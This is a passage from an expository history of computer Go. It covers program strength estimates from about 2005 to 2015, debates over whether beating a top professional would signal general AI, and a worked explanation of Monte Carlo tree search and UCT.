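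Other reviewers reached similar conclusions with less extreme scores. The British Go Association's *Go Professional II*, a review of a commercial version of Reiss's program, reports wins by over 100 points against that program, Many Faces and Handtalk, each of which received a nine-stone handicap. The reviewer thought Reiss's program would be a decent challenge for anyone below 10 kyu.

Makers did not always exaggerate. The last game in the table, from a 2005 exhibition in Gifu, Japan, looks like proof that Many Faces had reached 1 kyu, but Fotland (2005), in *Gifu Exhibition game*, denied it. He had asked for a handicap of three or four stones, and a professional who had watched the program suggested playing even. The boy was nervous on stage, with a professional commenting on the game as he played, so he avoided fights and gave away points in the endgame. Fotland thought the program was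 much weaker than 1 kyu in the opening and early middle game. (Wedd lists the game with a 15-stone handicap, possibly by confusion with the Korean game of 2001. Fotland's email, written within days of the event, is the better source.)

Someone then asked Fotland how this could fit with the British Go Association's *Many Faces of Go, version 11.0*, in which a reviewer of about 1 kyu gave the program nine stones and won. The two results are 8½ ranks apart. Fotland's answer accounts for about half of that:

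- The program in Gifu was an experimental version that had beaten version 11 in 85% of 40 test games, by an average of 25 points, so he put it about two stones ahead.
- Japanese ranks were generous, and he guessed that the boy would be 3 or 4 kyu on IGS, an internet Go server. That is another two or three ranks.

The boy's nerves, luck, and how well each player handled a program would have to explain the remaining four ranks or so. The reviewer could not beat Handtalk with the same handicap and blamed its frequent swindle attempts, so results also depended on which program a person found awkward to play.

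Internet servers could have settled much of the uncertainty about how strong programs were. A server bases a rank on many games against many opponents, so one game against a nervous opponent has little effect. But players can still learn to exploit a program's weaknesses there, and a server rank has to be converted to compare it with ranks on other scales. The British Go Association describes the scale of the KGS server as slightly weaker than the European one, close to the American one and rather stronger than the Japanese one.

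Board size also complicates the comparison. In August 1997 Janice Kim gave Many Faces three stones on a 9×9 board and lost. A month earlier, she had given Handtalk 25 stones on the full board and won. One extra stone on the small board offsets about six ranks, so three stones offset about 15, which is a fair handicap for a 1 dan professional against roughly a 9 kyu. The 9×9 game therefore fits the other evidence better than the number of stones suggests, although it is weaker evidence because Kim was playing several opponents at once.

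### What people thought between 2004 and 2006

Graepel told Ross in 2004 that Go programs "can hardly beat even mediocre amateur players". Van der Werf wrote that the best programs competed "at only a moderate human amateur level" and found them nearly as weak on the 9×9 board. R&D World's *Computer Cracks Go Game* (2005) reported that no program could yet beat a good amateur.

In August 2006 the Taipei Times gave more exact figures, putting the best program at about 9 kyu. Graepel estimated that Microsoft's own program, which chose moves with the help of about 180,000 professional games, played at about 10 kyu. Charles Matthews, a 3 dan from Cambridge, had heard that the top programs were 8 kyu or perhaps 7 kyu, but he doubted it. A 7 kyu is nine ranks below a 3 dan, so he should have found it hard to give such a program a nine-stone handicap, but he did not. His experience fits a rank of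 9 or 10 kyu better, or weaker.

The 2005 Cotsen Open, a human tournament in the United States, was a harsher test. The program SlugGo, which ran on two dozen small computers and added whole-board search to GNU Go, entered at 9 kyu, and the program SmartGo entered at 10 kyu. Together they won one of their ten games. If the pairings were even and the ranks correct, they would have done that badly in only about one tournament in a hundred. By the European formula, a 10% chance of winning at this level corresponds to a deficit of about three ranks, which suggests the programs were 12 or 13 kyu. But this estimate rests on a single win, and a second would have reduced the deficit to two ranks.

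The Computer Olympiads of 2004 and 2005 can't establish how strong the programs were by human standards, because the programs played only one another. In 2004, Go Intellect won on the full board, with Many Faces second, and van der Werf's Magog came third on the 9×9 board. These results show which program did better at that event, but they can be related to human ranks only if one of the entrants has already been tested against people. Comparisons between the two years are also unreliable, because Many Faces did not take part in 2005.

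Tests of isolated skills could also be misleading. Van der Werf trained a program to predict the moves of strong players, then tested it and human players on three games. At each turn, they chose between the move a strong player had made and a random move nearby. The program was right 89.6% of the time. Two players ranked 2 kyu scored 92.9% and 89.3%, and one ranked 5 kyu scored 85.5%, so by this test the program was about 2 or 3 kyu. But when it played whole games against GNU Go, always choosing the move it ranked highest, it lost every one. It misplayed some of the tactical fights and occasionally lost large groups.

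### From 10 kyu to a top professional

A 10 kyu player is ten ranks below 1 dan and 18 below 9 dan, if the amateur scale is extended beyond its usual end. Van der Werf and computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* both treat a 9 dan professional as equal to a 9 dan amateur on this extended scale, which makes the gap 18 stones. On the European scale, 10 kyu is 1100 points and a 9 dan professional is 2940, a difference of 1840 points, or 18.4 stones. Because the first handicap stone counts only half, a fair game would require about 19 stones.

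The answer depends mostly on the rank assumed for the program:

| Evidence | Program's rank | Stones below a 9 dan professional |
|---|---|---|
| Handtalk against trainee professionals, 1997 | 5½ kyu | 14 |
| Estimates for the best programs, 2006 | 9 to 10 kyu | 17 to 18 |
| Go++ against Gailly, 2003 | 13½ kyu | 22 |
| Many Faces against Müller, 1998 | 23½ kyu | 32 |

A range of 14 to 22 stones seems reasonable for a professional who knows little about the program. The 2003 game gives only a lower limit on the strength of Go++, so it does not show that the gap was as large as 22. The 32-stone figure is closer to what an expert might have managed against an older program after looking for its weaknesses.

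All these figures assume that one rank is worth one stone even across 18 ranks, though handicaps usually stop at nine stones. A single game gives this some direct support. Many Faces, given 15 stones, beat a Korean trainee in 2001, and a top professional would be about three stones stronger than the trainee, which brings the handicap to 18. However, a program that loses its lead in unnecessary fights may need more stones than the ranks imply. The best professionals were also stronger than an average 9 dan, which could add another stone.

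Chess programs, by contrast, had already caught up with the best human players. In 2003 Kasparov drew matches with two of them, Deep Junior and X3D Fritz. In June 2005 the chess machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the ten highest-rated players in the world, by 5½ points to ½ in a six-game match.

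## What beating a top player was expected to show, 1965 to 2015

In 2005 the best programs were still about 18 stones weaker than a top professional, and few people had said exactly what a program's win over one would show. In 1997 a newspaper reporter made the plainest statement that such a win would mean AI was approaching human intelligence. Researchers mostly made smaller claims, and around 2005 people arguing about the singularity seem to have given Go little attention.

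### Good's two papers of 1965

Alan Turing introduced I. J. Good to Go when both were wartime codebreakers. In *The Mystery of Go*, a 1965 article for New Scientist, Good predicted that Go would be even harder to program than chess, because its principles are more mysterious and "depend more on judgment". For example, an experienced player may call a move too timid, or too close to the enemy, but be unable to convince a beginner. Good thought a program could be made to play reasonably well either by formalising the principles of good strategy or by designing it to learn.

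Good published his Go article and his paper on ultraintelligent machines in 1965, but there is little sign that he connected the two subjects. He had already described the intelligence explosion in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). The section headings of the paper on ultraintelligent machines cover communication, memory and meaning, but not games. The Go article doesn't discuss what a winning program would show. Good thought that a computer could play well once someone had expressed the players' judgements in precise numbers. That would be a large advance in understanding Go, and it wouldn't require a general mind.

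### Chess stops counting

People had earlier looked to chess as a sign of approaching general AI, but some stopped doing so before Deep Blue had won a match. In February 1996, Deep Blue won the first game against Kasparov but lost the match. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times article from that month carried in The Spokesman-Review, reports how several well-known thinkers reacted.

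Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind about what winning at chess would show. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he had treated chess as a creative pursuit comparable to music, and had guessed that a program able to beat everyone at it would have to be generally intelligent. After Kasparov lost a game to Deep Blue, he said, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared Deep Blue to a machine that flies without flapping its wings. The philosopher John Searle thought a chess machine no more important than a pocket calculator. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, disagreed with both and was willing to call what Deep Blue did thinking, because it combined brute force with some selectivity in its search.

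Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked what "new arbitrary measure" would replace chess. He suggested a computer that plays Go, or one that can fill in a tax return without triggering an audit. Saffo was early in naming Go as the successor to chess, though the word "arbitrary" suggests he thought neither test would prove much.

Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, noted that many people were rushing to say the victory had no bearing on the future of AI. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, compared computer chess in *AI as Sport* (1997) to a genetics in which researchers had spent decades breeding fruit flies for races: "we would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player, and McCarthy thought this showed how little anyone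 understood about how people play. He wanted tournaments with strict limits on computation, such as one second per move on a standard machine, so that programmers could win only by finding better ideas.

McCarthy thought Go would be harder than chess to win by speed alone. People split a position into parts, analyse each part and then consider how the parts interact. Chess programs could skip this and search the whole board, but he considered this way of analysing a position "absolutely necessary for Go". He imagined chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide, which people would play almost as well as ordinary chess, but which the programs of the time could not have searched deeply.

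### Who said that a win would be a sign

Less than three months after Kasparov's defeat, the reporter George Johnson wrote in *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (The New York Times, July 1997) that a win over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". He reasoned that a decent Go program would need to recognise subtle patterns and draw on intuitive knowledge, which he called the hallmark of human intelligence. He quoted Fotland as saying that brute-force search was worthless for Go and that "you have to make a program play smart like a person".

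Most of the experts whom journalists interviewed did not go as far as Johnson. In 2002 Katie Hafner wrote a similar article for the same newspaper. ChessBase's *Forget chess* (2002) excerpts it and adds objections from the chess company's staff. Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told Hafner that chess had been the fruit fly for studying logic and that Go might be "the fruit fly for studying intuition". Fotland expected a strong Go program to teach people more about making computers think like humans than a strong chess program had. Both were recommending Go as a subject for research, which does not imply that a program able to beat top players would be close to general AI.

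Bouzy and Cazenave argued in their survey that Go required new problem-solving methods, which would "probably" be of interest in other domains. Müller went a little further in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Chips Stacked to Master Japanese Chess*, saying that playing a game well raised the same kinds of questions as solving problems in real life. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, called the Go programs' poor play a "scandalous weakness" that AI research would overcome sooner or later. In a separate answer that doesn't mention Go, he said he thought an AI system could raise itself to higher and higher intelligence by thinking about AI, but that AI had not reached the level at which this could begin.

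Popular writing also spread the idea that Go was special. Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* described the game as seemingly the "Achilles' heel" of computer science. In August 2008 the technology writer Kevin Kelly commented on a program's win against a professional who had given it a nine-stone handicap. He wrote in The Technium's *Another One for the Machine* that winning at Go had "seemed a uniquely human achievement", and he crossed it off his list. The next items were making art, holding a conversation and laughing at a joke. The best programs still needed a huge handicap at the time, and Kelly did not suggest that general AI was any nearer.

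### What singularity writers discussed instead

When Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005, Go was the obvious example of a game that computers still played badly, but his main example from games was chess. He had predicted in 1990 that a computer would be world chess champion by 2000, and he had suggested to Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team that they combine fast search with a neural network trained on master games. A review in The New York Review of Books of one of his earlier books attributes to him the view that computing power alone can solve any solvable problem. Someone who holds that view has little reason to treat Go as special, since they would expect computers to master it too, only later than chess.

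His critics argued about other things too. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2005), a blog post by the Australian economist John Quiggin, drew 76 comments, and *Singularity draft review* (Quiggin, 2005), posted a week later, drew 61. Nobody mentioned Go in either. Quiggin and his readers argued over how long chips could keep improving, whether cheap computing would raise economic growth, and why software was still so bad. Readers who doubted that AI was close pointed to speech recognition and everyday knowledge. The only mention of Deep Blue came from a commenter who said that if desktop AI was 20 years away, a supercomputer of 2005 ought to have some limited form of AI, and "instead, we have Deep Blue".

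A better test is a list kept to record such signs. Andrew Davison, a computer vision researcher in London who took the singularity seriously, published *Singularity Indicators* on his web page from 2008 to 2011. He included a walking robot, brain implants that let monkeys move a robot arm, an automated supermarket warehouse and the Kinect depth camera, but no Go result. He added entries in July and September 2008, but none about the win that had impressed Kelly in August. In 2011 he asked a group of leading roboticists about the singularity. Most doubted that superhuman AI was close, citing the great trouble robots still had handling everyday objects.

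Language was another alternative to Go as a sign of approaching general AI. Matt Ridley, reviewing a later book by Kurzweil, recalled that after 1997 "wise folk" had dismissed chess as a game of logic and said computers would not master puns, similes and humour.

Go programmers don't seem to have been preoccupied with the question either. In 2007, members of their mailing list discussed a plan by Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, to build a champion Go machine. The replies were mainly about search techniques and whether Deep Blue was a scientific achievement or just a technical one.

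Two blog discussions, one list and one thread suggest that the claim was more common among journalists, and in a milder form among Go programmers, than among people who wrote about the singularity, though they can't prove that nobody in the last group saw Go as a marker. Even in 2014, the blog post *Computers and Go* treated the connection as an open question, asking whether the game's difficulty showed that warnings of an AI catastrophe were overwrought, or whether the programs' recent progress supported the warnings.

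### The argument and its weak points

Johnson's conclusion depends on an argument with three steps:

1. Beating a top professional at Go requires judgement.
2. Judgement is a general ability, which people also use outside Go.
3. A program that beats a top professional therefore has a general ability, and general AI is close.

The fact that people need judgement to play Go well doesn't mean that a program does, as the history of chess had just shown. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. He helped design a program that tried to imitate a grandmaster's thinking, and later said he had not understood that brute force, rather than selectivity, would succeed. ChessBase's staff expected the same to happen in Go. They wrote that many chess programmers had tried to copy human pattern recognition but had ended up with a traditional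 number-crunching program.

Johnson's article answers this by explaining why brute force looked hopeless in Go. But computers were getting faster. If their speed doubled every 18 months to two years, the 21 or so doublings needed to search Go as deeply as Deep Blue searched chess would take 32 to 42 years, which puts such a machine between 2029 and 2039. It would also have needed a good way to score positions. Still, in 1997 nobody could rule out that faster hardware and a cleverly built evaluation function, useful only for Go, would eventually win.

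A long tradition supports the second step. Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, wrote in an early paper that games provide "a microcosm of intellectual activity in general". He thought that even simple games call on learning from experience, argument by analogy and the testing of hypotheses. But the machine he described in the paper is a good counterexample to the marker argument. He built it from matchboxes and coloured beads, and it learned noughts and crosses by trial and error. It could therefore learn from experience, which he had listed as a specifically human accomplishment, but it was useless for anything except that one game.

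People's general ability also shows more in how they learn Go than in how well they play it. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a fan of the game, told Johnson that a reasonably intelligent person could learn Go well enough in a few months to beat every existing program. That person, who was not designed for Go, could then learn something else. A program that specialists have adjusted for ten years does not show the same ability, even if it plays better.

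McCarthy's version of the second step is stronger because he named a particular mechanism. People split all sorts of problems into parts, so a program that could do this in general would be valuable. But a program might also split up a Go board by a method that works only for Go. Berlekamp and Wolfe's endgame mathematics already did something close to this, and it didn't help with other kinds of problems.

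The last step is the weakest, because even a program with one general ability could lack most of the others. McCarthy thought that AI was furthest from human level in common sense, and that programs did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading. Writing a Go program does not require solving either problem.

A much narrower argument than Johnson's holds up fairly well against these objections. Good had named two routes to a strong program, writing down the principles and having the program learn, and by 2000 the first was bringing smaller and smaller gains. One of the Go programmers in Hafner's article said that in the long run a strong program would have to learn from its own mistakes, "and no one knows how to do that yet". On this view, a win would probably mean that someone had made progress in machine learning, and learning methods are easier to reuse than a library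 of Go patterns.

### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows where the disagreement lies. Let N be the hypothesis that general AI is near, say within 20 years, and let W be the event that a program beats a top professional by some fixed date. Then

odds of N after W = odds of N before W × P(W if N) / P(W if not N).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that someone is 10% confident that general AI is near (odds of 1 to 9) and thinks a win has an 80% chance if it is. Their confidence after a win then depends only on how likely they think a win is if general AI is *not* near.

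| Chance of a win if general AI is not near | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that general AI is near, after a win |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 82% |
| 5% | 16 | 64% |
| 20% | 4 | 31% |
| 40% | 2 | 18% |
| 80% | 1 | 10% |

Johnson's claim makes sense for someone near the top of the table. ChessBase's staff belonged near the bottom, since they expected a specialised method to win first. Their expectation had some support, because specialised programs had already beaten the best humans at checkers, Othello and chess. But those same methods had failed at Go, so the three earlier cases are a poor guide to how soon a program would beat the best Go players.

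The date of a win also affects how strongly it suggests progress towards general AI. Computers get faster and programmers find new tricks even without such progress, so a specialised program becomes more likely to win as time passes. An unexpected win in 1998 would have been harder to explain that way than a win in 2030.

The same rule applies to the years without a win. If the deadline passes without a win, someone in the 5% row should lower their confidence that general AI is near from 10% to about 2%. The answer to both halves of the 2014 blogger's question can therefore be yes. Anyone who planned to treat a win as strong evidence that general AI was near should have treated the programs' long failure as evidence that it was not.

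The method a program uses to win also affects how strongly the win suggests that general AI is near. The wins in the 40% row can be divided into those by a method that also works well outside Go and those by a method that works only for Go. If general AI is near, say the chances of these two kinds of win are 70% and 10%. If it is not near, say they are 5% and 35%. A win by an unknown method then raises confidence that general AI is near from 10% to 18%. Learning that the method works well outside Go raises it to 61%, while learning that it works only for Go lowers it to 3%, because a more general method would probably have won if general AI had been near. With these numbers, a reader would learn far more about whether general AI is near from the program's technical description than from watching the match.

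### How the forecasts turned out

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals of his generation, by four games to one without a handicap. Hut had told Johnson in 1997 that such a win might take a hundred years, "maybe even longer". Hsu wrote in October 2007 that a machine of world-champion strength was possible within ten years. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, told WIRED that it might take ten years, though he added that he didn't like making predictions.

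| Forecaster | Game | Forecast made | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | Chess | 1957 | Up to 10 years | 40 years |
| McDermott | Chess | 1996 | "Many years" | Just over 1 year |
| Hut | Go | 1997 | 100 years or more | 18.6 years |
| Hsu | Go | 2007 | Up to 10 years | 8.4 years |
| Coulom | Go | 2014 | About 10 years | 1.8 years |

David Levy, a chess master known for his bets against chess programs, gave 2035 as the year a program would beat a top Go player, 19 years later than it happened. Reiss told Hafner in 2002 that a computer was unlikely to "drub" a strong human player any time soon, and that people would be talking about the problem for many decades.

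Hut and Coulom both overestimated the wait by a factor of about 5.4. Hut was an outsider looking a century ahead, while Coulom was one of the best-informed people in the field and was looking only ten years ahead, so expertise did not prevent the error. Simon, by contrast, underestimated the wait. Five forecasts that happened to get into print are too few to show how experts generally err.

The win came as a shock because forecasts had put it later, but surprise alone is weak evidence about general AI. If someone thought a win by 2016 had a 2% chance whether or not general AI was near, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the win should not change that person's view of how near general AI is.

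Hsu's forecast was the most accurate of the five, but he was wrong about the method. He planned to win by the kind of intensive search that had worked for Deep Blue, whereas AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search guided by neural networks. Shriver (2007) started a mailing-list thread about Hsu's plan, *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go*, in which another contributor quoted Hsu's hunch that Monte Carlo techniques "won't play a significant role" in beating the best humans on the full board. That contributor thought Hsu had lost his credibility by saying this, while another thought the remark was accurate because there was no evidence yet that the techniques would play such a role.

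## Monte Carlo tree search brings programs to strong amateur level, 2006 to 2015

A month after Hsu published his plan, Crazy Stone, a program built on the Monte Carlo techniques he doubted, had overtaken the classical programs on the full board. Programs of this kind played many games out to the end and counted the wins instead of using a hand-written evaluation function. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* (Coulom, 2007) reported that the program ranked 2 kyu on the KGS server. By early 2015, Monte Carlo programs had gained about 14 of the 18 stones that separated the best programs of 2005 from a 9 dan professional.

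### Scoring a position with random games

A playout continues the game with random moves for both sides until the board is full enough to score reliably by counting stones and surrounded points. One random game is weak evidence of who is ahead, but the average of thousands gives a rough estimate. Because both sides play equally badly, a group with plenty of room for eyes survives most playouts, and a nearly surrounded group dies in most of them.

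Bruce Abramson tried evaluating positions with random games on a small Othello board in 1990, and Brügmann brought the method to Go three years later in *Monte Carlo Go*. His program, Gobble, had only the rules of Go and a ban on filling its own eyes. Without that ban, no group could stay alive and the random games would never end. Brügmann, a physicist, also borrowed simulated annealing, in which the moves start almost random and gradually become less so, much as atoms settle into a crystal when a metal cools. Gobble reached about 25 kyu on the 9×9 board. Most of the field regarded it as a curiosity, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), and little happened for ten years.

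Bouzy and Helmstetter, in *Developments on Monte Carlo Go*, then showed that the annealing was unnecessary. Their program Oleg could play 10,000 random 9×9 games, or playouts, a second on an ordinary computer. Early in a game, playout scores have a standard deviation of about 45 points, so the average of n playouts has an error of about 45/√n, which is 1.4 points after 1,000 playouts and less than half a point after 10,000. With 10,000 playouts per move, Oleg beat the version using 1,000 by an average of 12.7 points. Another tenfold increase gained only 3.2 points.

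Adding playouts helps less and less because the playouts average over replies that no sensible opponent would play. Suppose a black move threatens a large capture, and only one of White's 50 possible replies stops it. A random player finds that reply in 2% of playouts. If Black wins 80% of the others, the move's average is at least 78%, even if Black always loses after the right reply. Further playouts estimate this average more precisely, but it remains too high. Bouzy and Helmstetter tried examining the opponent's replies separately, but the results were disappointing.

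### Crazy Stone's growing tree

Crazy Stone solved this problem by using earlier playouts to guide later ones. Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) describes how the program stored the first moves of its playouts in a tree and recorded how each move had done. It then chose successful moves more often, for both players. In the example above, White's one good reply soon has the best record, so later playouts choose it increasingly often and the average for Black's move falls towards its true value.

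Bouzy had also combined playouts with a tree, but his program permanently discarded moves that looked bad. Coulom thought this dangerous, because a move can look bad until the search finds a strong follow-up. Crazy Stone gave such moves fewer playouts but never stopped trying them.

He also had to decide how to value a position from the results of the moves available in it. The average result is too low because it includes playouts that began with bad moves. The best move's result is too high because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually a lucky one. In his tests with 128 playouts, the average was about 3 points too low and the maximum was 37 points too high. He settled on a mixture that was 1.4 points too low.

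### The UCT rule, with one round worked by hand

In the same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, published a simpler rule for choosing moves in the tree, together with a proof that it works. They treated each position as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler wants to play the machine that has paid best so far, but also needs to try the others in case one of them is better. Their rule, UCT (short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees"), balances the two aims. A program that uses it repeats four steps until its time runs out:

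1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program picks moves for both players with the UCT formula until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. **Expansion.** It adds that position to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** It runs a playout from there to the end of the game.
4. **Update.** It adds the result to the record of every move it passed through in the tree.

The formula gives each move a score, and the program selects the move with the highest:

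score = W/N + c × √(ln T / N)

Here N is the number of playouts that have tried the move, and W is how many of them the player making the move has won. T is the total number of playouts for all moves in that position, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant c, which the programmer chooses, sets how much the program explores. W/N is the move's winning rate so far. The other term is a bonus for moves that the program has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N grows. The program gives every move one playout before it uses the formula to choose between them.

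Suppose Black has three candidate moves after 30 playouts, and c is 1. The counts are from an example in Coulom's 2007 talk.

| Move | Wins / playouts | Winning rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9/15 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 1.08 |
| B | 2/6 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| C | 3/9 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.95 |

Move B has won only a third of its playouts, but it scores slightly higher than the other moves because the program has tried it so little. The program therefore selects B. It picks White's reply by the same formula, now counting White's wins, and reaches a position that isn't in the tree. It adds the position to the tree and plays a random game from there.

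If White wins that game, B's record goes from 2/6 to 2/7 and the total rises to 31. B's score drops to 0.29 + 0.70 = 0.99, so A gets the next playout. If Black wins, B's record becomes 3/7, its score rises to 1.13, and the program tries B again. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most playouts or, in some versions, the one with the best winning rate.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the chance of choosing a wrong move falls to zero with enough playouts, but not that this happens soon. In their experiments on artificial game trees, UCT needed roughly as many playouts to find the right move as ideal alpha-beta search needs positions, so larger trees still required more playouts. But UCT was faster when a small chance of error was acceptable, and it could stop at any time and still give a reasonable move.

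Counting wins also dealt with a fault that Müller had found in his own program, which could not tell when to take risks. Crazy Stone at first averaged the final scores of its playouts, but by 2007 it was counting wins. A program that counts wins plays safely when ahead and gambles when behind, so it tends to win by half a point and lose by a lot, as Coulom put it in his slides.

### Sequences that random play misreads

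Crazy Stone won the 9×9 tournament at the 2006 Computer Olympiad, but it was still weaker than GNU Go over matches of 100 games. Coulom found that it beat GNU Go 25% of the time with 4 minutes per game, 32% with 8 minutes and 36% with 16. Luck could account for part of that rise, since each percentage has a standard error of four or five points, but later results confirmed the trend. This was a great change from the classical programs, which gained almost nothing from extra computing time.

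Most of the losses came from long tactical sequences that GNU Go read easily. The clearest example is the ladder, where a random attacker almost never chooses the correct side at every step, so the chased stones escape in most playouts even when a beginner can see that they are lost. Random playouts also misjudge races between two surrounded groups to capture each other. If Black must choose correctly between two plausible moves five times in a row to win such a race, random play succeeds in only one playout out of 32.

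The tree can correct such errors if it grows deep enough to contain the whole sequence. This is much harder with several fights on the board, because the search has to consider moves in one fight mixed with moves in the others. Huang and Müller, in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* (2013), list simultaneous fights among the well-known weaknesses of these programs.

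One example is the "two safe groups" problem. Suppose White has two groups that are both safe with correct play, and Black can win only by killing one of them. If each group survives 70% of random playouts, independently of the other, both survive in only 49%. The program playing Black then estimates that it has a 51% chance of winning a game it has already lost. Seki, a standoff in which neither player can safely attack first, also causes trouble, because a random player will sooner or later make the move that ruins it.

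### How Go knowledge came back

Coulom doubted in 2006 that searching the whole board in this way would be reasonable on 19×19, and the plain method did fail there. With almost no Go knowledge, Crazy Stone played at about 10 kyu on the 9×9 board but only about 30 kyu on the full one, he reported a year later. He then had it learn from human games which moves people tend to play, using features such as the surrounding stones and the distance from the previous move. The program used these patterns to make its playouts more realistic and to search only the likeliest moves at first, adding others gradually. That version reached 2 kyu. The gain was clearly very large, though its exact size is uncertain because 30 kyu is the bottom of the scale.

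The program MoGo, originally written by Sylvain Gelly and Yizao Wang, improved its playouts with patterns that its programmers wrote by hand. Each playout chose at random among a few moves that fitted one of the patterns, so it looked more like a real game and was more likely to settle local fights correctly. But *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a 2012 overview of the method, warns that playouts made of stronger moves can make the program weaker. Playouts need some randomness for their errors to cancel out in the average, because playouts that always follow the same rule repeat the same mistakes.

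MoGo's other main improvement was to share statistics between playouts. Gelly and Silver (2011) call the method RAVE in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*. It develops a technique from Gobble, which had credited a move with the results of all playouts containing it, however late the move was played. On an empty 9×9 board, 81 playouts give each possible first move one result. But Black plays on any given point in roughly half of those playouts, so sharing gives each move about 40 results.

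The shared results are less reliable, because a move that saves a group now may be worthless ten moves later. MoGo therefore scored a move as

(1 − β) × its own winning rate + β × its shared winning rate,

where β starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as the move collects playouts of its own. This worked so well that MoGo did best with the exploration constant c set to zero. Its programmers had thus dropped the bonus on which the proof about UCT depends, since the shared statistics kept updating the estimates of neglected moves anyway.

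Monte Carlo tree search was fairly general. By 2012 researchers were using it in games such as Hex and Amazons, in scheduling, and in competitions where a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and has to play it. Classical Go programs had produced nothing so reusable. But the method needs an exact simulator and a clear final result, which few real problems provide, and the patterns that made it strong on the full board applied only to Go. On the earlier argument that the method matters more than the win, tree search was modest evidence of progress towards general AI, and its spread to other problems was better evidence than its results at Go.

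### From nine stones to four

In 2007, MoGo beat Guo Juan, a 5 dan professional, in a 9×9 game with ten minutes per side. In March 2008, it played three slower 9×9 games in Paris against Cătălin Tăranu, a Romanian 5 dan professional, and won one. computer-go.info reports that MoGo was supposed to run on a cluster of 32 eight-core machines, but the cluster failed during the first game and left it with a single four-core computer. MoGo won the second game, when all 256 cores were working.

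Tăranu then gave MoGo a nine-stone handicap on the full board and won. The cluster failed again for part of the game, yet MoGo killed a group early and still seemed ahead at move 200. Tăranu started a ko fight at move 208, and he later brought a dead group back to life by winning a bigger one.

MoGo won with the same handicap in August 2008 against Myungwan Kim, an 8 dan professional, this time running on 800 cores of the Dutch supercomputer Huygens. Tree search can use so many processors because each can run its own playouts. But 800 playouts run at once are worth less than 800 run in succession, because they can't be guided by each other's results.

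Handicaps shrank quickly after that. The table's last column uses the European rating formula to convert each handicap into a gap in strength. A win by the program suggests the gap was smaller than this figure, and a loss suggests it was larger.

| Year | Program | Professional opponent | Stones | Result for the program | Stones below a 9 dan professional at which the game would be fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
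| 2008 | MoGo | Cătălin Tăranu, 5 dan | 9 | Lost | 9.7 |
| 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | 9 | Won | 8.8 |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 8 | Won | 9.0 |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 | Won | 8.0 |
| 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun, 9 dan | 7 | Won | 6.5 |
| 2010 | Zen | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 6 | Won | 7.0 |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 | Won | 3.5 |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 | Won by 2½ points | 3.5 |

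These are single games, and wins attract more attention than losses, so the table probably overstates the programs' strength. The hardware also varied widely. MoGo ran on 800 cores against Kim, while programs at an event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, according to computer-go.info.

Ranks on KGS are better evidence, because the server computes them from even games against many ranked opponents. The strongest classical programs had reached 6 kyu there. Zen, a Japanese program, held 1 dan in 2009 and had reached 5 dan by 2012. At 4 dan, it was already in the top 5% of about 30,000 ranked players. Crazy Stone held 5 dan in January 2012 and 6 dan in March 2014.

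Matches without a handicap fit these ranks. John Tromp, a 2 dan amateur who co-wrote the proof about ladders, had bet that no program would beat him in a match by the end of 2010. He won the bet by defeating Many Faces of Go, which by then also used tree search. In January 2012, he lost a new match to Zen by three games to one.

Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a German 6 dan amateur, played Crazy Stone without a handicap in a best-of-five match in 2014. Crazy Stone won the first game by 1½ points, and Dickhut won the next three. One win in four games would put the program a little under one rank below him, at roughly 5 dan, but four games leave a wide margin of error.

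### The gap in early 2015

By then, the best programs were about four stones below a 9 dan professional. The wins against Ishida and Yoda suggest a gap of 3½ stones or less, and the loss to Dickhut suggests nearer 4½. According to *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017), the programs were generally about 6 dan. On the European scale, that is a gap of 3.4 stones. The strongest active professionals may have been another stone ahead, since Ishida, for example, had won his major titles in the 1970s.

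A gap of four stones is a little over a fifth of the 18 stones estimated for 2005, and a larger fraction of the roughly 14 stones implied by the classical programs' 6 kyu rank on KGS. It is still a large gap. By the European formula, a player 3½ stones weaker than a 9 dan professional wins about one even game in 100, and a player 4.4 stones weaker wins about one in 250.

Programs had much less room to improve on the 9×9 board, where Fuego had beaten Zhou without a handicap in 2009, the first such win by a program against a 9 dan professional.

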